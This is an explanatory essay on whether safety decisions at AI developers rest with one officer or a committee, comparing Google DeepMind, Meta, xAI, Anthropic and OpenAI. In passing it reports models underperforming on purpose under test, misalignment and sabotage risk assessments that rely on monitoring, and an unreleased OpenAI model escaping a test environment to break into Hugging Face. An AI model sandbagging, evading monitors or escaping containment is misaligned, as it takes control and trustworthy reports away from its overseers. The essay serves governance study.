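# Should safety decisions at AI developers rest with one officer or a committee?

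## What a safety decision is and who can make it

Companies that build advanced AI models have to decide, several times in the life of each model, whether it is safe enough to train further, use internally, release to customers or keep available after release. A *safety call* is a decision to continue, restrict, delay or stop any of these steps on safety grounds. Some companies give these calls to an *accountable officer*, one named person who makes or approves the decision and answers for it. Others give them to a *deliberative committee*, a group that discusses the case and reaches a joint recommendation or decision. Most combine the two, and outsiders often find it hard to work out how.

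METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed written policies for these decisions in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The policies tend to cover what to test for in more detail than who decides. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, likewise finds that even the fuller policies sometimes lack clear decision authority.

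### The steps and the evidence

The safeguards a company requires depend on what it plans to do with the model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk, for instance by helping people with limited resources develop a biological weapon. When a model reaches such a level for misuse by outsiders, Google requires adequate safeguards against misuse before external release, but not before internal use or further training. When a model reaches the level for speeding up AI research, Google also requires adequate safeguards before high-risk internal use, because some of the danger comes from what the model does inside the company. For further training, Google requires only adequate security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

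Developers can also choose how widely to release a model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has separate categories for internal, limited and controlled deployment and for closed and open release. The company can later cut off access in every case except open release, where it publishes the weights and nobody can take the model back. So a safety decision often falls between full release and no release. In September 2026, for example, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and restricted who could use it, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

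What reaches the decider is a file of evidence, which staff build up in roughly this order:

1. Testers measure what the model can do. Meta typically tests a version without safety measures, to see the risk at its worst. Google sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, so that a warning comes before the model gets there.
2. Engineers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or monitoring accounts for misuse, and testers then try to get round them.
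3. Analysts estimate the *residual risk*, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. For models at a critical level Google adds a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is one example of what such a file now holds. Its topics include models of how an attacker might proceed, assessments against the critical levels, tests by outside organisations, and whether the model noticed it was being tested and underperformed on purpose.

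Answering the question takes judgment as well as the file. When Google estimates residual risk, it weighs how well the safeguards work, how wide the release will be, how often people have tried similar misuse before, and what other companies' public models can already do. The last consideration is *marginal risk analysis*, the argument that a model adds little risk because other developers' models already pose it. Careful people could disagree about how much it should count, and Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Because thresholds don't settle the decision, it matters who applies them.

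### Four powers

The phrase "one officer or a committee" runs together four different powers:

- To *recommend* is to tell the decider what to do. The decider is free to do something else.
- To *decide* is to settle whether a step goes ahead and on what conditions.
- To *block* is to stop a step that the decider wants to take. A person with only this power can prevent a release but cannot bring one about.
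- To *reverse* is to undo a decision afterwards, usually by withdrawing a model or narrowing access to it.

A body is advisory if it has only the first power, and binding if it has at least one of the others. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) examines how a board's decisions could be made to bind an AI company. A company can sign a contract to obey an outside board, but if it then ignores the board, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. For a board inside the company, legally binding decisions are very difficult and perhaps impossible to arrange. The paper identifies only one such board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content, not on model releases.

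Advisers have some informal leverage because they can go public or resign. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The public resignations embarrassed Axon, but they also effectively ended the board.

An invented example shows how different people can hold these powers. A company has a new model that writes excellent software and, in tests, also finds exploitable flaws in the control systems of water plants. A review group of six specialists reads the results and recommends releasing the model only to vetted customers, after two more weeks of work on the safeguards. The head of research, who makes the release decision, accepts the restriction but refuses the extra two weeks. The head of security, who can block any launch while the model's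 weights are poorly protected, finds a gap in their storage and delays the launch by four days. A month after launch, a committee of the board of directors learns that some customers have bypassed the safeguards and orders the company to withdraw the model from all but thirty customers.

A journalist could truthfully write either that a single executive decides on releases at this company or that a committee has the last word. Small changes would shift the real power without changing anyone's title. If the head of research can dismiss the head of security, the head of security's block is worth little. If the company had published the model's weights, the board committee could not have reversed the release. And if the committee hears about customers only through the head of research, it will reverse only what the head of research lets it see.

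Real companies also split the powers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one safety officer decide together. At OpenAI, a group advises the chief executive, who decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. Governments sometimes hold the fourth power as well. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its public release in June 2026.

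### The case for each side

A single officer can act faster than a committee, which has to assemble first, and everyone knows who is responsible for the decision. Speed matters most when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part in a vote) or a high required majority can bias a board towards inaction, and that a board without the power to call urgent meetings cannot respond properly to emergencies. Inaction isn't always cautious, because a deadlock delays a model only if its release needs the committee's approval. If the model launches unless the committee objects, a deadlock lets the launch go ahead.

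The case for a committee is that it brings more knowledge and is harder to pressure. Suppose any one reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a subtle flaw in the safeguards, and three reviewers look independently. The chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, nearly double the lone officer's chance. But if the three then vote without persuading one another, the chance that a majority has noticed is only about 35%, which is worse than the officer's. The extra knowledge helps only if the member who sees the problem can convince the others or block the release alone. But if each member can block alone and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, the committee will hold up about 27% of harmless releases. These calculations assume that the reviewers judge independently, and three people with the same training and the same blind spot would notice little more than one person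 would.

A chief executive who wants a particular answer has to win over several people on a committee, but only one subordinate if a single officer decides. Schuett and colleagues note that a conflict of interest can have an outsized effect on a small board. They also note that management can disband an internal board at any time, and that its members have less protection if they argue for unpopular measures. A committee of seven employees who all report to the same executive may be no better at resisting pressure than one officer whom only the board of directors can dismiss. Resistance to pressure probably depends more on who appoints and pays the reviewers than on how many there are.

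Experts surveyed in 2023 supported a board risk committee and a chief risk officer about equally. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what the leading developers should do, and received 51 responses. One statement proposed a board risk committee, a permanent group of directors that oversees how the company manages risk, and 30 of the 37 people who answered agreed (81.1%). Another proposed a chief risk officer, a senior executive responsible for risk management, and 30 of the 38 who answered agreed (78.9%). The researchers found no public sign at the time that the leading developers had either.

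That is weaker support for either side than it looks. Average agreement across all 50 statements was 85.2%, slightly higher than for either proposal, and the researchers suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. Respondents rated each statement separately and never had to choose between the two. Neither statement gave the officer or committee the power to decide on a release. The closest statement to that question was that at least two people should make critical decisions, such as moving a model into production, and 32 of 38 respondents agreed (84.2%). If anything, this counts against leaving the decision to one officer, but requiring two people to approve it is not the same as giving it to a committee.

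### Four tests, and why hospitals can help

Judging whether an arrangement works requires looking at how it performs, not just at opinion surveys. Four tests cover most of what people argue about.

*Consistency* is the degree to which similar cases get similar decisions, regardless of who judges them. A single officer may decide consistently for years, but that consistency may be lost when the officer leaves. With a committee, decisions may vary depending on which members attend.

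*Capture* is the drift of a reviewer's judgments towards the interests of the institution or people under review, and it seldom requires bribery. Schuett and colleagues describe two ordinary routes. A company that funds its ethics board directly can use the money as leverage, and a company that supplies the board's information can withhold it, delay it or bury it in long documents. A third route is the reviewer's position in the organisation. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Google planned to move 90 specialists who assess the risks of its Gemini models out of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, from September 2026. They would join the division that handles public policy and government relations. Separating the assessors from the people who build the models might make them freer, but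 the move also puts them in a division with a stake in how governments see the company.

*Diffusion of responsibility* means that each person feels less responsible when several share a decision. People usually cite it as an argument against committees, but it can also happen between groups. Schuett and colleagues worry that when an ethics board helps with risk assessments, other teams may rely on its work and assess risks less thoroughly themselves. The same problem arises when an officer signs whatever the review group sends up.

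*Expertise* means knowing enough about a matter to judge it. For a model release, that requires technical knowledge first, then law and ethics, and also some familiarity with how the company really works. Expertise is in tension with freedom from capture, because the insiders who know the model depend on the company, while outsiders are freer but see less, especially if they work part-time.

AI companies provide very little evidence on any of these. They make few major safety decisions, most of them in private, and there is no public case of two decision-makers judging the same release independently. Hospitals provide much more. *Clinical ethics consultation* helps staff, patients and families with ethical questions about a patient's care, such as whether to continue life support for someone who can no longer speak. For decades, some hospitals have used one consultant, some a small team and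 some a full committee, often for the same kinds of question, so researchers can compare the three.

The comparison has limits. The consultant mostly gives advice, and doctors, patients and families decide. So most of the evidence is about advising, the first of the four powers, and we can learn much less from it about deciding, blocking and reversing. A consultation also concerns one patient, and the people it affects can usually take part, whereas a model release can affect millions of people who are not consulted. Finally, hospital services handle many cases a year, while a developer makes a handful of major release decisions, each about a model that differs from the last.

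If experienced hospital reviewers decide similar cases differently, AI developers, who have handled fewer cases, have little reason to expect to be more consistent. Agreement among hospital reviewers would not show that AI developers can be consistent too, because it may only result from long practice.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Of these three developers, Google DeepMind comes closest to a committee and Meta to an officer. xAI has published too little to place.

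Google DeepMind has several advisory councils. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president Helen King, which evaluates projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams. An AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg works alongside it on extreme risks from future systems. The Launch Review forum makes the release decisions. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) states that it "approves model releases" but doesn't explain who sits on it or how it votes. The AGI Futures Council, which brings together senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, only makes recommendations.

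None of these names appears in the governance section of the current safety framework, version 3.1 of April 2026. In that section, which is one paragraph long, Google assures readers that responsibilities are clear at every level without stating what they are. Elsewhere, the framework requires "the appropriate governance function" to find the residual risk acceptable before a model at a critical level is released externally or put to high-risk internal use. Google DeepMind (2025) was slightly more definite, describing a "corporate governance body" that would review the safety case and have to approve it before general release. "Body" suggests a committee, while "function" could mean one person or a whole department. The change may mean nothing, but it does not help an outsider tell who decides. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt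 a deployment independently of executives, and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer.

In the second version of Meta's framework, which the company announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* on 8 April 2026, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk together assign a model its risk level before safeguards. Research and product teams then review the residual risk, with a multidisciplinary group "as needed". Meta describes the final decision in two ways. In one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director may approve a deployment, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. In another, deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. Only the first account lets the Director release a model alone, and neither clearly lets the Director block a release that the Chief AI Officer wants.

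The Chief AI Officer also supervises the Director and controls the Director's staff, budget and computing power. Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, but the reports go to the company's internal governance function and the same two executives. Meta requires a separate risk review for new launches, and its board of directors has general oversight of compliance. Still, the arrangement offers little protection against capture, because the person with the most say over releases also supervises the person who assesses them. It provides better answerability than Google's, since anyone can tell which two people to ask.

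xAI, the developer of the Grok models, uses the phrase "risk owners", which sounds like the officer model. xAI (2026), in its framework of 30 June, brings them in only under incident reporting, where their job is to reduce known risks and watch for critical incidents. It gives no names or posts, and nothing in the framework makes these people the ones who decide on a release. The Future of Life Institute complained that no procedure at xAI connected a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. Its evidence ran only to 3 June, and the newer framework does answer part of the complaint: xAI now makes acceptance of the risk a precondition for public release. But it will go ahead if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", and the sentence leaves out who does the determining. The same gap runs through its provision for emergencies, under which xAI may temporarily shut down a system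 that has become too risky to keep running. That is a power to reverse, and the framework assigns it to no one in particular.

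## Anthropic: the chief executive and one safety officer decide

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes its safety decisions under a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It published the first version in September 2023, before any other company had a policy of this kind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Under this version, two people make the final decision: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the *Responsible Scaling Officer* (RSO), a staff member designated to put the policy into practice.

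These two people now have more room for judgment than they had in 2025. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) matched levels of capability with sets of required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, gives the company's two reasons. The first is that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. The second is that reaching a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards, so the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had reached one.

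Anthropic kept its existing protections, but most of the stronger ones are now recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included this change in a list of complaints about the company in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports Amodei's answer that the company needed the flexibility. Williams and Freund were hostile to the change at first but came to mildly favour it, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and because an escape clause had always made the commitment conditional. The officers used to compare a model's safeguards with a list. Now they mostly judge whether an argument is good enough, so it matters more who they are.

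### From risk report to decision

The argument comes in a *Risk Report*, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and those internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports considered. For each threat, Anthropic estimates the residual risk, and then explains whether the benefits justify it. The second report, published in August 2026, has 186 pages. Anthropic lays down these steps:

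1. The company's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report together with the criticism. They make the "ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow from it.
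4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and to the *Long-Term Benefit Trust* (LTBT), a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that selects some of its directors.

Anthropic tried out the first two steps in October 2025 with a trial report on the risk of sabotage by its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names two internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, on its front page, and their review was published alongside one by METR. This is a good way to keep people from avoiding personal responsibility for a group's work, because readers can see who wrote the argument and who checked it.

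Ordinarily, then, staff make a recommendation, the chief executive and the RSO decide, and the board and the trust find out afterwards. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the two disagree. But it asks for a joint determination, and the RSO's duties include approving development and deployment decisions, so the RSO can presumably block a release but not approve one alone. Anthropic also doesn't explain who can dismiss the RSO, so this power may be weaker than it looks.

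Anthropic also releases models more often than it publishes Risk Reports. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report also discusses whether internal deployments that no report covered at the time still seem reasonable. So outsiders may hear about an internal model only after Anthropic's staff have used it for weeks.

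The two-person rule has one exception. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the LTBT must also both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Suppose a new model could give a would-be poisoner some useful help, and three rival models already give the same help. The officers' approval is enough if they would accept the risk even without the rival models, because Anthropic's filters catch nearly all such requests. If they accept it only because the rival models already give that help, the board and the LTBT must approve too.

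This is a sensible place for a committee, because any developer can point to the others, and the people running a company in a race have the most reason to find the argument convincing. But the RSO interprets the policy, and so decides whether the argument played a "major role" or only a supporting one. The officers could avoid the extra approval, perhaps without noticing, by persuading themselves that the filters were good enough on their own. Williams and Freund suggest the simpler rule of requiring the board's approval for any model above a certain capability level, whatever the argument for releasing it.

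### What the officer does

Anthropic gives the RSO six duties. The RSO proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves development and deployment decisions under it, and receives reports of violations. The RSO also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and makes sure that the work has enough resources. One person who holds the first four duties would probably know the policy better than anyone and apply it consistently, but could also propose changing an awkward rule instead of enforcing it.

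Something like this happened in the policy's first year, though on small matters. In October 2024 Anthropic listed how it had fallen short of its own requirements. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the tests the policy named. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and one set wasn't designed to establish the required safety margin. Anthropic answered three of these four lapses at least partly by changing the policy, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It judged that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk. The reasons it gave for the changes are plausible, since a rushed test every three months may well be worse than a careful one every six.

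The threshold for automated research is a harder case. Until February 2026 one threshold, "AI R&D-4", was roughly the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the change wasn't simply a way to avoid the work.

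Only a higher threshold remained, and Anthropic revised it in April and again in July. Anthropic now counts a model as crossing it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is a plausible main cause. Doubling the pace is a demanding standard. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the pace would need an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

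Under the July revision, AI tools that make research dramatically faster than it would be without them do not meet the threshold if something else, such as a shortage of chips, keeps the overall pace level. The earlier wording had left this case open. Anthropic excluded it because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which makes sense as a definition. But the same threshold also helps determine when Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers, and the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy. The two people under review therefore helped narrow the conditions for the review. The change took effect a week before 15 July, the cut-off date for the models in the August report.

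The chief executive and the safety officer can't revise the policy without approval from the board, which must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). This is one of the few decisions under the policy that require a committee's agreement. Anthropic publishes each revision with a note of what has changed.

### The checks on the two officers

Several other checks work by making sure that more people know what the officers have done:

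- Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and they have a choice of recipients. One is the RSO, and at least one other is an executive who doesn't report to the RSO. When the report concerns the RSO's own conduct, a member of the board must be among the recipients.
- The board receives a summary of all such reports every quarter, and hears promptly about any that prove correct and involve a material safety risk.
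- At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report.
- About once a year, an outside firm or organisation reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

Each has a limit. The rule for reports about the RSO has no equivalent for reports about the chief executive, who takes part in every one of these decisions. Before July, Anthropic shared the complete report with all staff who had regular clearance, a larger group than the current 200 employees. It narrowed the group because some of the evidence was very sensitive and the company was growing quickly. The annual review covers only procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that the officers had read the criticism and notified the board without asking whether they had made the right decision.

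External review of a report's substance is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Since April 2026 the LTBT has also been able to request a review at any time, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or depend on it for their survival. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could have requested a review of the August report but had not. Even when a review is compulsory, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, normally after the officers have decided. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

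Many people can observe the decisions that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make, but few can block them. An RSO who knows that 200 colleagues will read the evidence still has a reason to be careful, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep employees from raising safety concerns in public. But scrutiny by employees works as a check only if somebody is willing to object.

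### Who has held the post

The first RSO was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who was also its chief technology officer. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over. The policy doesn't name the current holder, although the main advantage of having a single officer is that everyone knows who is responsible.

Kaplan and McCandlish were both experts, having been among the physicists who worked out the "scaling laws", which describe how language models improve as developers increase their size, data and computing power. Few people could be better qualified to notice that a test had underestimated a model's abilities. A full-time safety officer recruited from another industry would have to rely much more on other people's judgment.

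Capture is a bigger worry, because both men also held senior jobs building the models they had to judge, and as founders they had a great deal to gain from the company's success. Nobody would need to press such a person to approve a model, since delaying it would delay their own work. The commercial stakes have also risen since then, and by late October 2026 Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public. But a founder is much harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, and is probably more willing to tell the chief executive no. Meta has nearly the opposite problem, because the person who assesses risk there works for the executive who wants to launch.

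The board and the trust could compensate for this, since the trust has no money at stake, but they are less likely to match the officers' technical knowledge. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment to its board of Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and a former White House deputy chief of staff. Someone with that background can ask whether the officers followed a sound process and whether they have a stake in the answer. But he would have to ask somebody else, most likely somebody who works for the officers, whether a set of biology tests was hard enough.

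### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In Anthropic's best-known safety decision, the officers were cautious in one respect and lenient in another. On 22 May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 and applied its ASL-3 protections for the first time. These were meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They included filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

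Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 was such a model, though it had been able to rule this out for every earlier Claude model. The policy's requirement, in place since October 2024, for a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold settled the matter. Failing to make that case counted in favour of stronger protections, even though nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. The officers adopted the stricter protections as a precaution and released the model at once, rather than spend more weeks testing or argue that the evidence of danger was weak. Supporters of the officer model hope for quick decisions like this, made under uncertainty and placing some burden on the company, although this one also let the launch go ahead.

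Eight days earlier, on 14 May, Anthropic had changed what the ASL-3 security standard required. The old wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. After that, the company could meet the standard without being able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the weights.

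Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened a requirement just before it had to meet it. He welcomed the new protections but thought a safety policy should not be run this way.

Anthropic called the change minor, and it gives two reasons for the change in the policy's list of revisions. First, it argues that the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one by finding a general way around the filters than by theft. Only a few employees could steal the model, so they add little to the risk. Second, it says the main fear in automated research is that an AI system inside the company will sabotage its work, and protecting the weights from thieves does little to prevent that.

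The second reason is sound. The first depends on how likely a theft is, because a single thief who put the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model. Having few possible thieves makes this less likely but no less harmful. Anthropic may have been right that the chance was too small to matter, but outsiders would find that judgment easier to believe if it had come months before the launch, or from someone other than the people about to certify that the company met the standard. The two officers did not act alone, since the board had to approve the revision, but a committee's approval did not remove the suspicion.

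More than a year later, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that do the filtering, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report. The company then revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse, although it still rated the risk no higher than "low". Changing who made the final decision would not have helped much here, because a committee would have relied on the same incorrect description of the safeguards as the officers did.

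### METR's reviews

People outside Anthropic rarely get to check whether its officers judged a risk correctly. The best opportunity so far came with the August 2026 report, in which Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October.

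The argument they reviewed has several layers. The section headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out eight claims, of which these carry much of the weight:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed.
- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
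- If a model is misaligned in ways that Anthropic knows about, or only in certain situations, the company's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

If all of these hold, a failure in one layer needn't be a disaster, because the others remain.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But Jurkovic and colleagues believed this mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that the company left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

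As far as METR could tell, the officers reached the right conclusion, but their argument was weaker than it looked. This weakness will matter more as models improve, because METR's confidence rested on the models' limited capabilities. At some point Anthropic will have to rely on its training and monitoring instead. Officers who approve a report of this quality when the risk is low might approve a similar one when the risk is higher.

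METR described its review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without seeing the systems themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to remove any passage. It removed nothing, and METR made small changes after hearing from the company but kept all its conclusions. The review was critical and appeared in full, which suggests that Anthropic didn't abuse its veto on this occasion.

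METR's other reviews support a similar conclusion. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR updated its review to account for them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. This disagreement was about the sort of judgment that the policy leaves to the officers.

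By then METR had much better access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). It could still remove confidential details. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that these details could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see, although that is better than having to trust only the officers' interpretation.

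In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's arrangement as voluntary and wants the law to require evaluators like these at other companies as well. The evaluators can learn nearly as much as the company's own risk staff and can make their conclusions public, but under version 3.4 they have no vote on whether a model is released.

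## OpenAI: a group advises, the chief executive decides, the board can reverse

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, involves more committees in its safety decisions than Anthropic does, but one person still makes the decision. An internal *Safety Advisory Group* (SAG) reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides. The board of the nonprofit that controls the company oversees these decisions through its *Safety and Security Committee* (SSC), and the board can reverse them.

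These rules come from Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. The framework is the second version of a December 2023 policy in which OpenAI (2023) created the SAG and a dedicated Preparedness team. A companion document from May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers compliance with new laws in California and the European Union. It did not replace the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

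### From test results to a decision

The Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could cause it: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

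A release normally goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and send the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report.
2. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it isn't sure, it can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.
3. For a model that has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It sets out how the harm could come about, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.
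4. The SAG recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them inadequate and proposes better ones or a narrower release.
5. The chief executive or his delegate accepts or rejects the recommendation and makes the "go/no-go" decision.

The SAG makes the final decision on some of the earlier questions. It decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case, and a model it places outside the framework skips the later steps. It also approves the *threat models*, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm and which OpenAI uses to derive its thresholds.

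The SAG can only advise on the release itself. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group's participation, and Appendix B states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it can't hold up a launch by declining to finish its review. OpenAI also asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

The leadership appoints the group's members and chair for renewable one-year terms, so a member who wants a second year depends on the person whose plans they are reviewing. The chair makes any final decisions needed for the group, so even the recommendation can come down to one person. If the SAG had seven members and five wanted to delay a model, the chair could still recommend release. Altman could release the model whatever the chair recommended, and only the board could overrule him.

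Despite its many committees, OpenAI has an officer model with advisers. Decisions can be made quickly, as in other officer models, and a fast track lets the SAG's chair and the leadership react at once to a sudden danger. Responsibility is also clear, except when Altman hands the decision to a delegate, whom the framework doesn't name.

The weakness is that the chief executive, who makes the decision, also answers for the company's revenue and competitive position. Anthropic's chief executive has the same conflict of interest but needs the agreement of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). No OpenAI employee has a comparable power to refuse.

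The two companies also treat marginal risk analysis differently. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is stricter than anything Anthropic requires of itself here, and it would prevent two companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But OpenAI requires no extra approval for this decision, which goes from the SAG to the chief executive as usual. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must agree when the marginal risk argument plays a major role.

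OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. This is a useful check because they could find out that Altman had overruled his advisers. The public couldn't find this out as easily, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but not the SAG's recommendation.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

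On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company explained that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds of a document mostly written in 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the wider changes. An unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and there was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity.

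OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet. The posts listed under OpenAI's *Safety* from 7 October to 9 November 2026 include a revised specification of how its models should behave, but no revised Preparedness Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes OpenAI's safeguards from training to release and leaves the old framework in place. The measures announced in August concern monitoring, security and alignment, and do not change who decides. As far as outsiders can tell, Appendix B still applies.

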